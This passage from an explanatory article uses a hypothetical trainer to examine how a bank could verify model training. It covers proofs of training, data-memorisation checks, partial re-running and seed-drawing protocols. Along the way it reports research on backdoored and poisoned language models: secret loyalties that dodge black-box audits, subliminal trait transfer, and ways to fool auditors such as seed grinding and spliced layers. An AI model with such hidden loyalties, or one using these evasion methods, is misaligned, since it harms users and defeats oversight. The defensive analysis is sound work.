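Proof systems of this kind handle additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime, so Snoogle has to turn each training step into equations between whole numbers.

Take a model with a single weight $w = 0.53$, which predicts $wx$. The input is $x = 1.27$, the correct answer is 1.00, the step size is 0.5 and the loss is half the squared error. If Snoogle stores every number in hundredths, the step becomes:

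| Operation | Equation |
|---|---|
| Prediction: weight times input | 53 × 127 = 100 × 67 + 31 |
| Error: prediction minus answer | 67 − 100 = −33 |
| Gradient: error times input | −33 × 127 = 100 × (−42) + 9 |
| Change: step size times gradient | 50 × (−42) = 100 × (−21) + 0 |
| New weight | 53 − (−21) = 74 |

The new weight is 0.74, while exact arithmetic would give about 0.738. Multiplying hundredths by hundredths gives ten-thousandths, so Snoogle divides by 100 after each multiplication and drops the remainder. Garg and colleagues cite this rounding as one reason that proving training was done correctly takes a lot of computation.

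Snoogle also has to prove that each remainder lies between 0 and 99. Otherwise it could claim a prediction of 5.00 and balance the first equation with a "remainder" of −43,269. It can use a lookup argument, which proves that every remainder appears in a public table of the numbers 0 to 99 without revealing the remainders themselves. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses lookup tables for the parts of a language model that additions and multiplications can't express, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

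In a real network, most of the equations come from matrix multiplications, and there is a shortcut for checking these. Suppose Snoogle claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry should be 50. The verifier picks a random vector, say $(1,2)$, and multiplies both sides by it. The left side gives $(63, 143)$ and the right side $(63, 145)$, which exposes the error. The check would miss this error only if the vector's second number were zero. If the verifier draws numbers modulo a 31-bit prime, the chance of that is about one in two billion. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

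The sumcheck protocol extends this idea to matrices that the verifier can't see. It turns the claim into one about a polynomial and, over several rounds, reduces that to a claim about the polynomial's value at a random point. Snoogle reveals the values needed to check this last claim and proves that they match its commitments. To avoid a live exchange with the bank, Snoogle can derive the random challenges from a hash of its earlier messages.

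The shortcut needs exact arithmetic. With a GPU's usual floating-point numbers, the two sides would round differently and the check would reject honest results. Existing systems therefore prove a version of the training that uses whole numbers like those in the table, which differs slightly from what a GPU normally computes.

### Joining the steps into one proof

The proof for each step includes hashes of the weights before and after it, so Snoogle can't swap the model between steps. The bank could check 10,000 such proofs one by one, but a method called recursion is more compact. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so Snoogle can produce a single proof that it checked two others and both were valid. It then does the same with pairs of these new proofs. After 14 rounds, the 10,000 proofs have been combined into one.

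*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that uses recursive proofs. With Kaizen, Snoogle would have a valid proof of the run so far after every step, so it wouldn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. The proof's size and the time needed to check it don't depend on the number of steps. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursive proofs to recurrent networks, which process sequences one element at a time.

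### What the proofs cost

Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression model, which is little more than a single neuron, on a 4 GB dataset of 262,144 records. The training alone took about a second. The proof took about 70 minutes, plus a preparation phase that they didn't time. About an hour of the 70 minutes went into checks on the data, which could be reused to prove the training of other models on the same dataset. This was still a big improvement on an earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model, which ran out of memory with only 2,000 data points.

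The first system designed for deep learning was *zkDL* (2023), by Haochen Sun and Hongyang Zhang. It takes less than a second to prove one update of a network with 10 million weights. Kaizen takes 15 minutes per update for a network of the same size. At 16 examples per batch, it would take about a month to prove a single pass over 50,000 images. The two networks differ in other ways, so these times don't measure how much recursion slows down proving.

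Proof systems for language models save work by proving only LoRA, a restricted kind of fine-tuning. The trainer leaves the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $B$ has 8 columns (a "rank" of 8), a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Liao and colleagues prove the complete update for models with up to 13 billion weights, but only for one batch. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines the proofs of a whole LoRA run.

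| System | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Full training of a logistic regression | About 70 minutes in total, plus preparation | Under 350 MB | About 27 seconds |
| *zkDL* | One step, 10 million weights | Under 1 second | | |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | All steps so far, 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
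| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step, 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds | | |
| Akgül and colleagues | All steps of a LoRA run | 17–31 seconds per step | 4.1–5.7 MB | Under 0.2 seconds |

At the faster speed, proving 10,000 LoRA steps would take Snoogle about 47 hours. Combining the proofs took Akgül and colleagues less than nine minutes on four GPUs. The simplified arithmetic raised the models' perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2–3%. Replay takes much less computation, but the scheme by Su and colleagues doesn't keep the data private if there is a dispute.

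Akgül and colleagues also approximate functions such as softmax, so their equations accept each new value within a small tolerance. As in proof-of-learning, this lets Snoogle alter values slightly at every step. When Akgül and colleagues changed the step size or an optimizer setting, the proof failed immediately, but those tests don't show what an attacker could achieve by staying within the tolerance.

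### Proving that the model is near an optimum

Even if Snoogle proves that it carried out every training step correctly, it can bias the model by choosing the random seed. Gefei Tan and colleagues raise this problem in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025). They propose that the prover instead show that the final model is close to the best possible one for the data, regardless of how the prover found it.

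This works when the loss is convex, meaning that it has the shape of a bowl. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is an example. The bowl has a single lowest point $w^*$, where the gradient is zero. If the slope rises by at least $\mu$ for every unit of distance from that point, then

$$\|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\mu}$$

A small gradient therefore guarantees that the model is near the optimum. With $\mu = 0.01$ and a gradient of length at most 0.0001, the weights are within 0.01 of the best ones. Snoogle can prove this by computing one gradient over the whole dataset at the final weights, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how many steps the training took.

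The bank then doesn't need to check the initialization or the data order, because neither affects where the lowest point is. Even if Snoogle started from rigged weights, arranged the batches maliciously or skipped gradient descent altogether, it would still have to deliver a model within the same small distance of $w^*$.

Snoogle can choose any model within that distance. If the weights can differ from the best ones by at most $r$, the score of an application $x$ can differ by at most $r\|x\|$. With $r = 0.01$ and an application of length 5, this is 0.05, so Snoogle could change the decision for some such applications that score within 0.05 of the cutoff, but not for any that score further away. The bank can narrow this margin by demanding a smaller gradient. If the penalty on large weights is weak, $\mu$ can be small, and the gradient must then be smaller to give the same guarantee.

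The optimum also depends on everything that defines the problem, including any random features. In the 2022 Fourier construction, training sets only the output weights, so the loss can be convex. Snoogle could rig the first layer, find the best output weights for it and give a valid proof that they are optimal. The backdoor would still work because it doesn't depend on the output weights. The bank would also have to control how Snoogle draws the random features.

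For deep networks, the argument fails because the loss has many low points, so a small gradient shows only that the model is near some flat point. Goldwasser and colleagues combine three copies of a network by majority vote, which makes the gradient exactly zero for any network, including one with a backdoor.

The newest system, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), also checks the result instead of the steps, but it proves much less. The trainer commits to a finished language model before an auditor chooses some test texts, then proves how well the committed model predicts them. For the benchmarked operations, the proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times don't grow with the length of the training run because the proof doesn't cover the training steps. It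 is essentially an accuracy test on a hidden model, so it would miss a rare trigger for the same reason as the bank's own random tests.

### A blueprint for frontier-scale pretraining

All these systems fall far short of proving the pretraining of a frontier model. An earlier estimate put the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could slow training by only about 2–10%. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and that special verification chips would take six to ten years.

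In this design, the trainer first commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a private specification of the training. During the run, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and separate devices hash the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks steps and entries to check. The trainer repeats the relevant computation and proves that the results match the earlier hashes and follow the specification. Unlike earlier systems, the proof would cover the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding.

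The low overhead comes mainly from sampling. To check a matrix multiplication, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about $10^{-20}$. But Snoogle might need to falsify far fewer. If 1,000 entries were false in a gradient matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the sample would miss them all about 98% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the hashes and traffic records to catch some smaller changes, but acknowledge that they have no theorem for deviations below 1%.

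The auditor also checks only some of the steps. The paper estimates that proving one full training step for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed training budget of $100 million. The paper suggests proving ten full steps, plus thousands of individual operations and small groups of layers, for about $326,000. The ten full checks would miss a single falsified step 99.99% of the time. The cheaper checks might include that step but would cover only a small part of it.

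Only some of this rests on measurements:

| Part of the design | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | Measured: 1.6–8.2% slower for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | Early version: 1.6–3.3% slower; target: 0.5–1.5% |
| Proving one full step at 405 billion weights | Estimated from assumed proving speeds |
| Final proof of about 200 KB | Estimated |
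| Matching network traffic to the numbers in the model | Open engineering problem |
| Proving gradient computation in floating-point arithmetic | Nobody had demonstrated it for a full language model |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the last item the riskiest milestone, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The measured slowdown also applies to only one way of dividing the work between GPUs. For another common method, the available repeatable settings reduced communication bandwidth within a machine by 64–89%, which the researchers propose to avoid by writing custom software. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, or reinforcement learning, though both are increasingly important in frontier AI. The 36-month estimate is a plausible research target, but it isn't based on a working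 system.

### Random inputs that the prover keeps private

Even a proof of every single step would not by itself exclude the backdoors of 2022 and 2026. If the random values $\rho$ are private, the proof establishes only that

$$\text{there exist } D \text{ and } \rho \text{ such that } M = \mathrm{Train}(D, \rho)$$

where $D$ and $M$ match the commitments. Snoogle's rigged first layer is a perfectly good value of $\rho$ for this purpose. The claim is true, so soundness offers no protection. Secrecy can make the problem worse, because an outside auditor who never sees the weights can't run even a weak statistical test on them.

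Snoogle's control over the initial weights depends on what the proof establishes. If Snoogle can supply the weights directly, it can design them. If the proof also shows that they came from a public generator and a short private seed, Snoogle can only choose among seeds. It can't even choose the seed if the seed comes from someone else, or from a joint procedure, after Snoogle has committed to the data and the algorithm.

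Akgül and colleagues offer two ways to choose the batches. In the public version, a secure generator derives every batch from a published seed, so the bank can work out which examples belong in each batch. Snoogle then can't pick clean batches that imitate poisoned ones, though it could still search for a convenient seed if it were allowed to choose the seed itself. In the private version, Snoogle never reveals the seed. The proof still shows that the examples come from the committed dataset and respect any agreed quotas. Hiding the batches adds only about 6% to the proving time, so the main drawback of the private version is that the bank can't tell how many seeds Snoogle tried.

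Their protocol uses a public hash for the starting weights. This is enough when the run starts from a well-known model, because anyone can compare the hash with that model's. But a hash of fresh random weights doesn't show how Snoogle drew them.

The frontier blueprint leaves the trainer more freedom. The private specification contains the seeds for shuffling and all other random values, and the auditor sees only its hash. The auditor's separate random seed determines what to check and has no effect on the training. The trainer also chooses the starting weights and commits to them. The protocol's first proof covers one training step from those weights, on examples the auditor picks at random, so a planted first layer would pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues could extend the specification so that the proof also covers deriving the starting weights from an agreed public seed, which would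 stop Snoogle from planting a first layer of its own design.

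## Checking which data were used, and poisoned data honestly declared

For a while after training on an example, a model does unusually well on it. Choi and colleagues use this temporary trace to check a trainer's account of its data. Their protocol, proof-of-training-data, takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof and is meant to work even against a prover like Snoogle, who might spend more on a false record than on the training itself. The declared data must have produced the checkpoints, and Snoogle must be unable to find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights through honest training.

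### Measuring the trace

The bank measures how much better the model does on a training example $d$ than on a held-out set $D_v$:

$$\mathcal M(d, W) = \operatorname*{mean}_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on an example. The bank compares $\mathcal M$ at the checkpoints before and after each stretch of training. Suppose the average error on held-out texts before a stretch is 3.20 and the error on one declared text is 3.25, so $\mathcal M = -0.05$. Afterwards the errors are 3.18 and 3.15, so $\mathcal M = 0.03$. The increase of 0.08 suggests that the model trained on this text during that stretch.

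Choi and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of the data used between two checkpoints peaked at the second checkpoint and then slowly faded. The same pattern appeared in the public Pythia models, and it was clearer in the larger ones. It seems to be weaker near the end of training, when the steps are small. That would weaken the test at the stage where no later training would undo tampering.

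The bank can also estimate how much declared data Snoogle skipped. It finds the cutoff below which the lowest 10% of held-out texts fall, ranked by their increase in $\mathcal M$. Few texts that the model trained on should fall below this cutoff, while skipped texts should behave like held-out ones. The skipped fraction $\kappa$ therefore satisfies

$$\kappa \le \frac{\text{share of declared texts below the cutoff}}{\text{share of held-out texts below the cutoff}}$$

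If 0.6% of the declared texts fall below the cutoff, Snoogle skipped at most about 6% of them. If 5.3% do, it could have skipped up to 53%. The higher limit doesn't prove Snoogle skipped anything, but the bank can use it to choose which stretch to re-run. In the GPT-2 experiments, the estimate distinguished stretches that used all the declared data from ones with as little as 5% missing.

A similar count tests the declared order. If the order were false, about half of the texts sampled from a stretch would show a larger increase than the median training text, and 65 or more out of 100 would do so only about 0.2% of the time. With a sample of 1% of the data, these tests together take about 1.3% of the computation used for training, not counting any stretches the bank re-runs.

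### Tying the initialization and order to the data

Snoogle could still pass these tests with a second dataset built to produce the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a 32-bit number that the prover picks. The seed determines the initial weights, the data order and the held-out examples. Changing a single character in one example produces different starting weights and an unrelated order, so Snoogle can't tailor a batch to weights it doesn't yet know. Choi and colleagues say this also rules out the forged logs that Kong and colleagues built to leave out a chosen example.

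The argument that no second dataset can work is only informal. It fails for linear models, which have a single best solution. In deep networks, reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the outputs. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ orderings, and random initial weights are equally likely to lead to any of them. Snoogle would therefore have to try an impossible number of seeds to land near one particular solution. This assumes that the reordered solutions lie far apart, which isn't true of every network.

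The method also requires the data to exist before training starts, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data during training.

### Undeclared additions

The protocol detects several ways of faking a training record. If Snoogle splices two runs together, the later checkpoints show no memorization of the earlier data. Snoogle could hide the jump in the weights by averaging the two models to create intermediate checkpoints, but those don't show the expected memorization either.

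Undeclared additions are much harder to catch, because the bank can't test the model's memory of texts it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added data to one stretch of training (50% more web text, or 5% computer code), the memorization test didn't detect it. But the weights moved noticeably further than in neighboring stretches, and re-running that stretch exposed the addition. A modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would still go undetected, as would some small direct edits to the weights. Snoogle might also disguise larger changes by using a smaller step size than it declared.

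Later researchers have harshly criticized the memorization test as a defense against backdoors. Liu and Sharma point out that a model that remembers the declared data may also have been trained on undeclared poison, and in their comparison the test was poor at detecting added data. Their own system, which repeats 1% of updates, caught additions large enough for effective poisoning almost every time. Su and colleagues used a memorization score as the only limit on their attacker, who flipped as many predictions as with no check. Their experiment is a little unfair to the original protocol, which also re-runs some stretches of training, but it shows that the bank shouldn't rely on memorization alone.

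### Re-running the last layers after every step

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method meant to catch a backdoor in a language model while the trainer is putting it in. After each step, the trainer reports the new weights, the batch and the settings. The auditor starts from the previous checkpoint, repeats the step for only the last layer or last few layers, and compares the results. If they differ by more than a threshold based on honest runs, the auditor rejects the step.

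This saves work because the gradient calculation runs backwards from the output, so the auditor can stop after a few layers. For a single step, these layers get the same update as in full training, apart from hardware noise. Over several steps, the trainer's early layers change while the auditor's stay frozen, and detection gets worse.

The experiments fine-tuned four models with roughly 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. With 10% of a batch poisoned, the trigger made them refuse 16–56% of harmless requests. With 25% poisoned, the refusal rate rose to 69–88%, but the models also refused 15–46% of requests without the trigger, so a user might well have noticed something wrong.

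When 10% of the data were poisoned, the last layer's weights differed markedly from the auditor's in most models. In the Llama model, they differed markedly only when 50% were poisoned, unless the auditor also checked a few earlier layers. The trainer could also run extra poisoned steps between the reported ones, but three hidden steps moved the weights more than three times as far from the auditor's as a single poisoned step did. The check was up to three times as fast as a training step, so checking every step would add at least a third to the training time.

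The auditor needs the previous checkpoint, the declared batch, all the settings and the same hardware as the trainer. The method also fits poorly with LoRA, which usually leaves the final layer unchanged. More seriously, the auditor never compares the early layers. Snoogle could combine the last layers from an honest step with early layers from a poisoned one, and the auditor would accept the result and use it as the starting point for the next check. The experiments tested poisoned batches and hidden steps but not this attack.

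Even a check of every layer would pass if Snoogle declared the poisoned batch.

### Secret loyalties in declared data

The bank then has to judge the data themselves. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how hard this is when the data give a language model a secret loyalty, meaning that it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage violence or sabotage when a user with extreme views wanted to help a certain politician. Otherwise, the models were supposed to behave normally.

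The training set had about 60,000 synthetic conversations, some showing the harmful behavior and others showing refusals when the user wasn't extreme or wanted to help a different politician. In new conversations that met the condition, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations without extreme intent and at most 1% of those about other politicians. A 7-billion-weight model trained without the refusals was much less selective, showing the loyalty in 22% and 19% of these two kinds of conversation, respectively.

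Testing the finished models revealed very little. Lamerton and Roger questioned the models directly, wrote the beginnings of their answers, and used three similar techniques. These revealed the loyalty only when the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best technique worked 17% of the time. An automated auditing agent also could not distinguish trained models from untrained ones until it was given both the politician and the condition.

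Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones at three ratios and trained a 7-billion-weight model on each mix. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated 100 random conversations from each mix from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

| Poisoned share of data | Loyalty shown when expected | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample |
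|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 | about 12 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 | about 6 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 | about 3 |

The samples are small, but they suggest that the monitor gives its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable at these ratios because at least a third of the flags are correct.

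It would be much harder with rarer poison. The experiment diluted the poisoned data by adding ordinary conversations, so each model still saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times. A simpler backdoor, with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. Lamerton and Roger also cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion weights during pretraining.

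In each sample, the monitor also gave two harmless conversations the top rating, a false alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, if a dataset had a million conversations, 250 of them poisoned, and the monitor flagged a third of the poisoned ones, the bank would have about 80 real cases among some 20,000 false alarms.

The poisoned conversations in this experiment are also easy to recognize, because they openly encourage violence. A planted loan application with an odd amount and the label "approve" looks like any other record. The bank would have to notice a pattern across many records, which it can't do with a monitor that rates them one at a time.

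Verifying the training is still useful here, because it lets the bank scan the data that Snoogle used instead of a sanitized copy. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data for this reason. Companies could filter the data before training and consult the record when they audit the finished model.

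### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that training data can pass on a trait without visibly mentioning it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favorite animal more often than before. This trait is harmless, but other researchers have passed on backdoors the same way, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

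Cloud and colleagues traced the effect to shared starting weights. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $w_0$, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that describes how the outputs on some input respond to each weight. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to match the teacher, using the squared difference as the error, its weights move by about $\eta J^{T}\!J\Delta$. The overlap with the teacher's change is

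$$\langle \Delta,\; \eta J^{T}\!J\Delta\rangle = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

This is never negative, whatever the input is about. Learning to continue number lists like the teacher therefore also tends to move the student towards the teacher's trait. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the argument doesn't apply.

The effect is real but fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student that mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favorite animals, compared with a baseline of 9%. When they removed the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that the student had seen in training, the figure fell to 13%. The best LoRA rank varied between animals, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

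That last result doesn't hold for every model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transmitted a preference to Pythia-160M, a small language model, while training all its weights.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the shared start is necessary. They compared pairs of small Pythia models whose initial weights and order of pretraining data were each either the same or different. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median increase over its own control in those cases.

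| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four results were far above chance, so a shared initialization isn't necessary, but the effect is usually much weaker without it. For example, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model for three animals.

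Starting the student and teacher from the same model seems to matter less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with a shared starting model in that setting. The teacher scores text that the student writes during training, so this isn't an ordinary dataset. A bank that agreed to this procedure would have to treat the teacher model as a declared input and ask where it came from.

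Cleaning the data might not remove the trait either. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers across the teacher's answers sharply reduced the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

### Fixing the data before drawing the seed

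If the bank makes Snoogle commit to the entire dataset before anyone draws the seed for the initial weights, Snoogle can't build a teacher from the student's starting weights, because they don't exist yet. Going by the table, this would reduce the typical effect from about 35 points to 1 or 2. That estimate is rough because Tang and colleagues trained students on the numbers after pretraining, not from the start of a run.

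Some risk would remain even then. The largest increase between models with different initial weights and data orders was 61 points. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers. Snoogle could train test models from many random seeds and keep a dataset that works on most of them. A late seed also offers little protection against ordinary poisoned examples with a trigger, because they don't depend on particular starting weights.

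In post-training, a late seed would probably do very little. The run starts from an existing model, so Snoogle can use the same model as its teacher. The seed then affects only details such as the data order and the random starting values of a LoRA correction. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's data mattered much more than the training seeds. Snoogle could therefore generate several sets of numbers and declare the one that worked best.

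Data added partway through a run create a similar problem. Snoogle could copy a checkpoint, train the copy to have a secret loyalty, and use that copy to write harmless-looking examples for the rest of the run. In Pythia-160M, teachers made from a checkpoint at step 85,000 passed on a preference more strongly to later checkpoints than to that checkpoint. Forethought also suggests that an attacker could calculate the difference between the original weights and the copy's, then search for innocuous data whose gradients reproduce it.

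Forethought therefore proposes that companies track and vet the origin of data generated midway through training before adding them. For data that arrive in installments, Choi and colleagues would derive a new seed from each installment. Snoogle then can't predict the order of the data while choosing them, but the model being trained still has the weights that Snoogle copied.

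## Who chooses the seed: supplied, shared and derived randomness

Drawing the seed after Snoogle commits to its data limits what Snoogle can plant, but someone still has to draw it. Goldwasser and colleagues name three options: the bank supplies the random values, Snoogle proves that it sampled them correctly, or several servers flip coins together. Each can fail if the two sides leave details unspecified. Shavit's rule, which requires a known generator and a short seed, makes it possible to calculate how much a trainer could still gain.

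### Why a seed helps when a list of numbers doesn't

If Snoogle publishes the random values behind a planted first layer, the bank learns nothing, because Snoogle can work backwards from the weights to random values that would produce them, as in the Fourier construction. For example, one common method turns a uniform random number of 0.975 into a weight of 1.96, so if Snoogle wants that weight, it reports that it drew 0.975.

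Snoogle can't do this with a short seed, because almost no list of weights can be generated from one. The first layer in the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues has 200,704 weights. Even if each weight could take only 1,000 values, there would be $10^{602{,}112}$ possible layers, and a generator with a 256-bit seed can produce at most about $10^{77}$ of them. A layer that Snoogle built around its key would almost certainly not be among them, so more computing power wouldn't help Snoogle find a seed for it.

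Shavit proposed the rule for a different reason, to catch developers who hide the size of a training run. A developer could report one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the previous one ended, or could claim that trained weights were the random initialization and that no training had happened yet. Trained weights have no short seed either, so a verifier applying the rule can catch both lies. In post-training, the rule can cover only the new random values.

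### The bank draws the seed

The simplest protocol has four steps:

1. Both sides fix the code, including the generator and the way its output becomes weights, batches and so on.
2. Snoogle commits to the data and settings.
3. The bank draws a seed at random and sends it to Snoogle.
4. Snoogle trains the model, and the bank checks by replay or a cryptographic proof that the random values came from this seed.

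If the bank sent the seed before step 2, Snoogle could compute the starting weights and choose data to suit them. The seed should also be too long to guess, say 128 bits. A very short seed is useful only when Snoogle picks it, because Snoogle then has few seeds to choose from.

Restarts create a loophole. Snoogle could train a model, dislike the result, report a crash and ask for another seed. Twenty reported crashes would give it twenty more seeds. Real runs do crash, so the bank can't treat every crash as fraud, but it can require a restarted run to keep its old seed.

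This protocol also convinces only the bank. A regulator or a rejected applicant might suspect that the bank picked the seed to suit itself or let Snoogle pick it.

### Snoogle proves that it sampled correctly

Snoogle cannot prove from the numbers alone that it drew them at random, because an honest draw from a normal distribution can produce any first layer, including a planted one. It can only prove how it produced the numbers, for example by running a public generator on some seed, and the bank still has to ask where the seed came from.

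Choi and colleagues' method derives the seed by hashing the dataset together with a 32-bit number, so it needs no second party. But Snoogle picks the number, so it can try all four billion values and keep the seed it likes best. If none works, it can add a space to one document, which changes the hash and gives it another four billion seeds to try. To prevent this, the hash can also include a random value that Snoogle couldn't have known when it committed to the data.

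### Flipping coins together

For the third option, Goldwasser and colleagues cite a coin-flipping protocol that Manuel Blum published in 1981. The usual version for several parties is called commit-then-reveal:

1. Each party picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it.
2. When all the commitments are public, each party reveals its string.
3. Everyone checks the strings against the commitments.
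4. The parties combine the strings bit by bit. A bit of the seed is 1 if an odd number of strings have a 1 in that place.

If the bank's string is 0110 and Snoogle's is 1011, the seed is 1101. As long as one party picks its string at random and the others choose theirs independently of it, every seed is equally likely, so one honest party is enough. The commitments keep the choices independent. Without them, Snoogle could wait for the bank to announce 0110 and then announce whatever string produces the seed it wants.

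The commitments don't force anyone to finish, though. In what is called the last-mover problem, whoever reveals last can work out the seed before anyone else and, if they dislike it, refuse to reveal and claim a network failure. Suppose Snoogle reveals last, a fraction $p$ of seeds suits it, and one refusal leads to a new round. Its chance of getting such a seed then rises from $p$ to $2p - p^2$, which is nearly double when $p$ is small.

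Colluding servers can gain much more control over the seed if the protocol leaves out missing strings. If $k$ of them wait until everyone else has revealed their strings, they can reveal any subset of their own, which gives them $2^k$ seeds to choose from. Twenty colluding servers would have about a million.

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds completely removes this kind of bias if half or more of the parties may cheat. The theorem assumes that the honest parties must end up with a coin even if the others quit, but the bank doesn't need a seed if Snoogle quits. The bank can have Snoogle commit first, then send its own string openly, and treat a refusal to reveal as a failed audit. Snoogle then gains by quitting only if it would rather lose the contract than train with that seed.

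A group of servers can instead split each string into shares beforehand, so that a majority can reconstruct any string that its owner withholds. This requires a majority of the servers to be honest, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues require only at least one honest server.

### Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes fresh random values on a schedule. NIST launched one in 2013 that issues a new value every minute. Snoogle commits to the data, code and settings, and the contract names a future beacon value, such as the first one after noon the next day. When that value is published, both sides hash it together with Snoogle's commitment to get the seed. Regulators and applicants can repeat the calculation years later.

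Everyone then has to trust the beacon's operator, who might see or choose a value early and tell Snoogle. Combining two beacons reduces this risk, but whichever operator publishes second could choose its value after seeing the first.

Snoogle could also exploit a loosely written contract. If the contract doesn't specify in advance which beacon value to use, Snoogle can choose among the 525,600 values the beacon issues in a year. Or it could commit to 1,000 slightly different datasets, wait for the beacon, and show the bank only the commitment that led to the best seed. The bank therefore needs to receive exactly one commitment before the value appears.

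### What the generator and the seed have to cover

All these protocols need a trustworthy generator. If Snoogle wrote the generator, it could build in the secret vector so that every seed led to planted weights. A standardized generator can also have a backdoor. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) put one in Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST had standardized. The generator should also be cryptographically secure, because with a weak one Snoogle may be able to solve for a useful seed instead of trying seeds one at a time.

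The seed must also determine every random value in the run. If it covers only the initial weights, Snoogle can still choose clean batches that imitate poisoned ones. A simple way to do this is to hash the seed with a label for each use, such as "dropout" or "data order". Each use then has its own stream of numbers, so drawing an extra number for dropout doesn't change the order of the data.

Any detail the two sides leave open gives Snoogle more initializations to choose from. Four acceptable generators, three ways to produce normally distributed numbers and ten possible orders for filling the layers give 120 different initializations from a single seed.

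### How far seed grinding gets

Suppose Snoogle can choose the seed. It can no longer build a first layer around its key, but it can use seed grinding, which means picking a key and trying seeds until an honestly generated layer happens to fit it.

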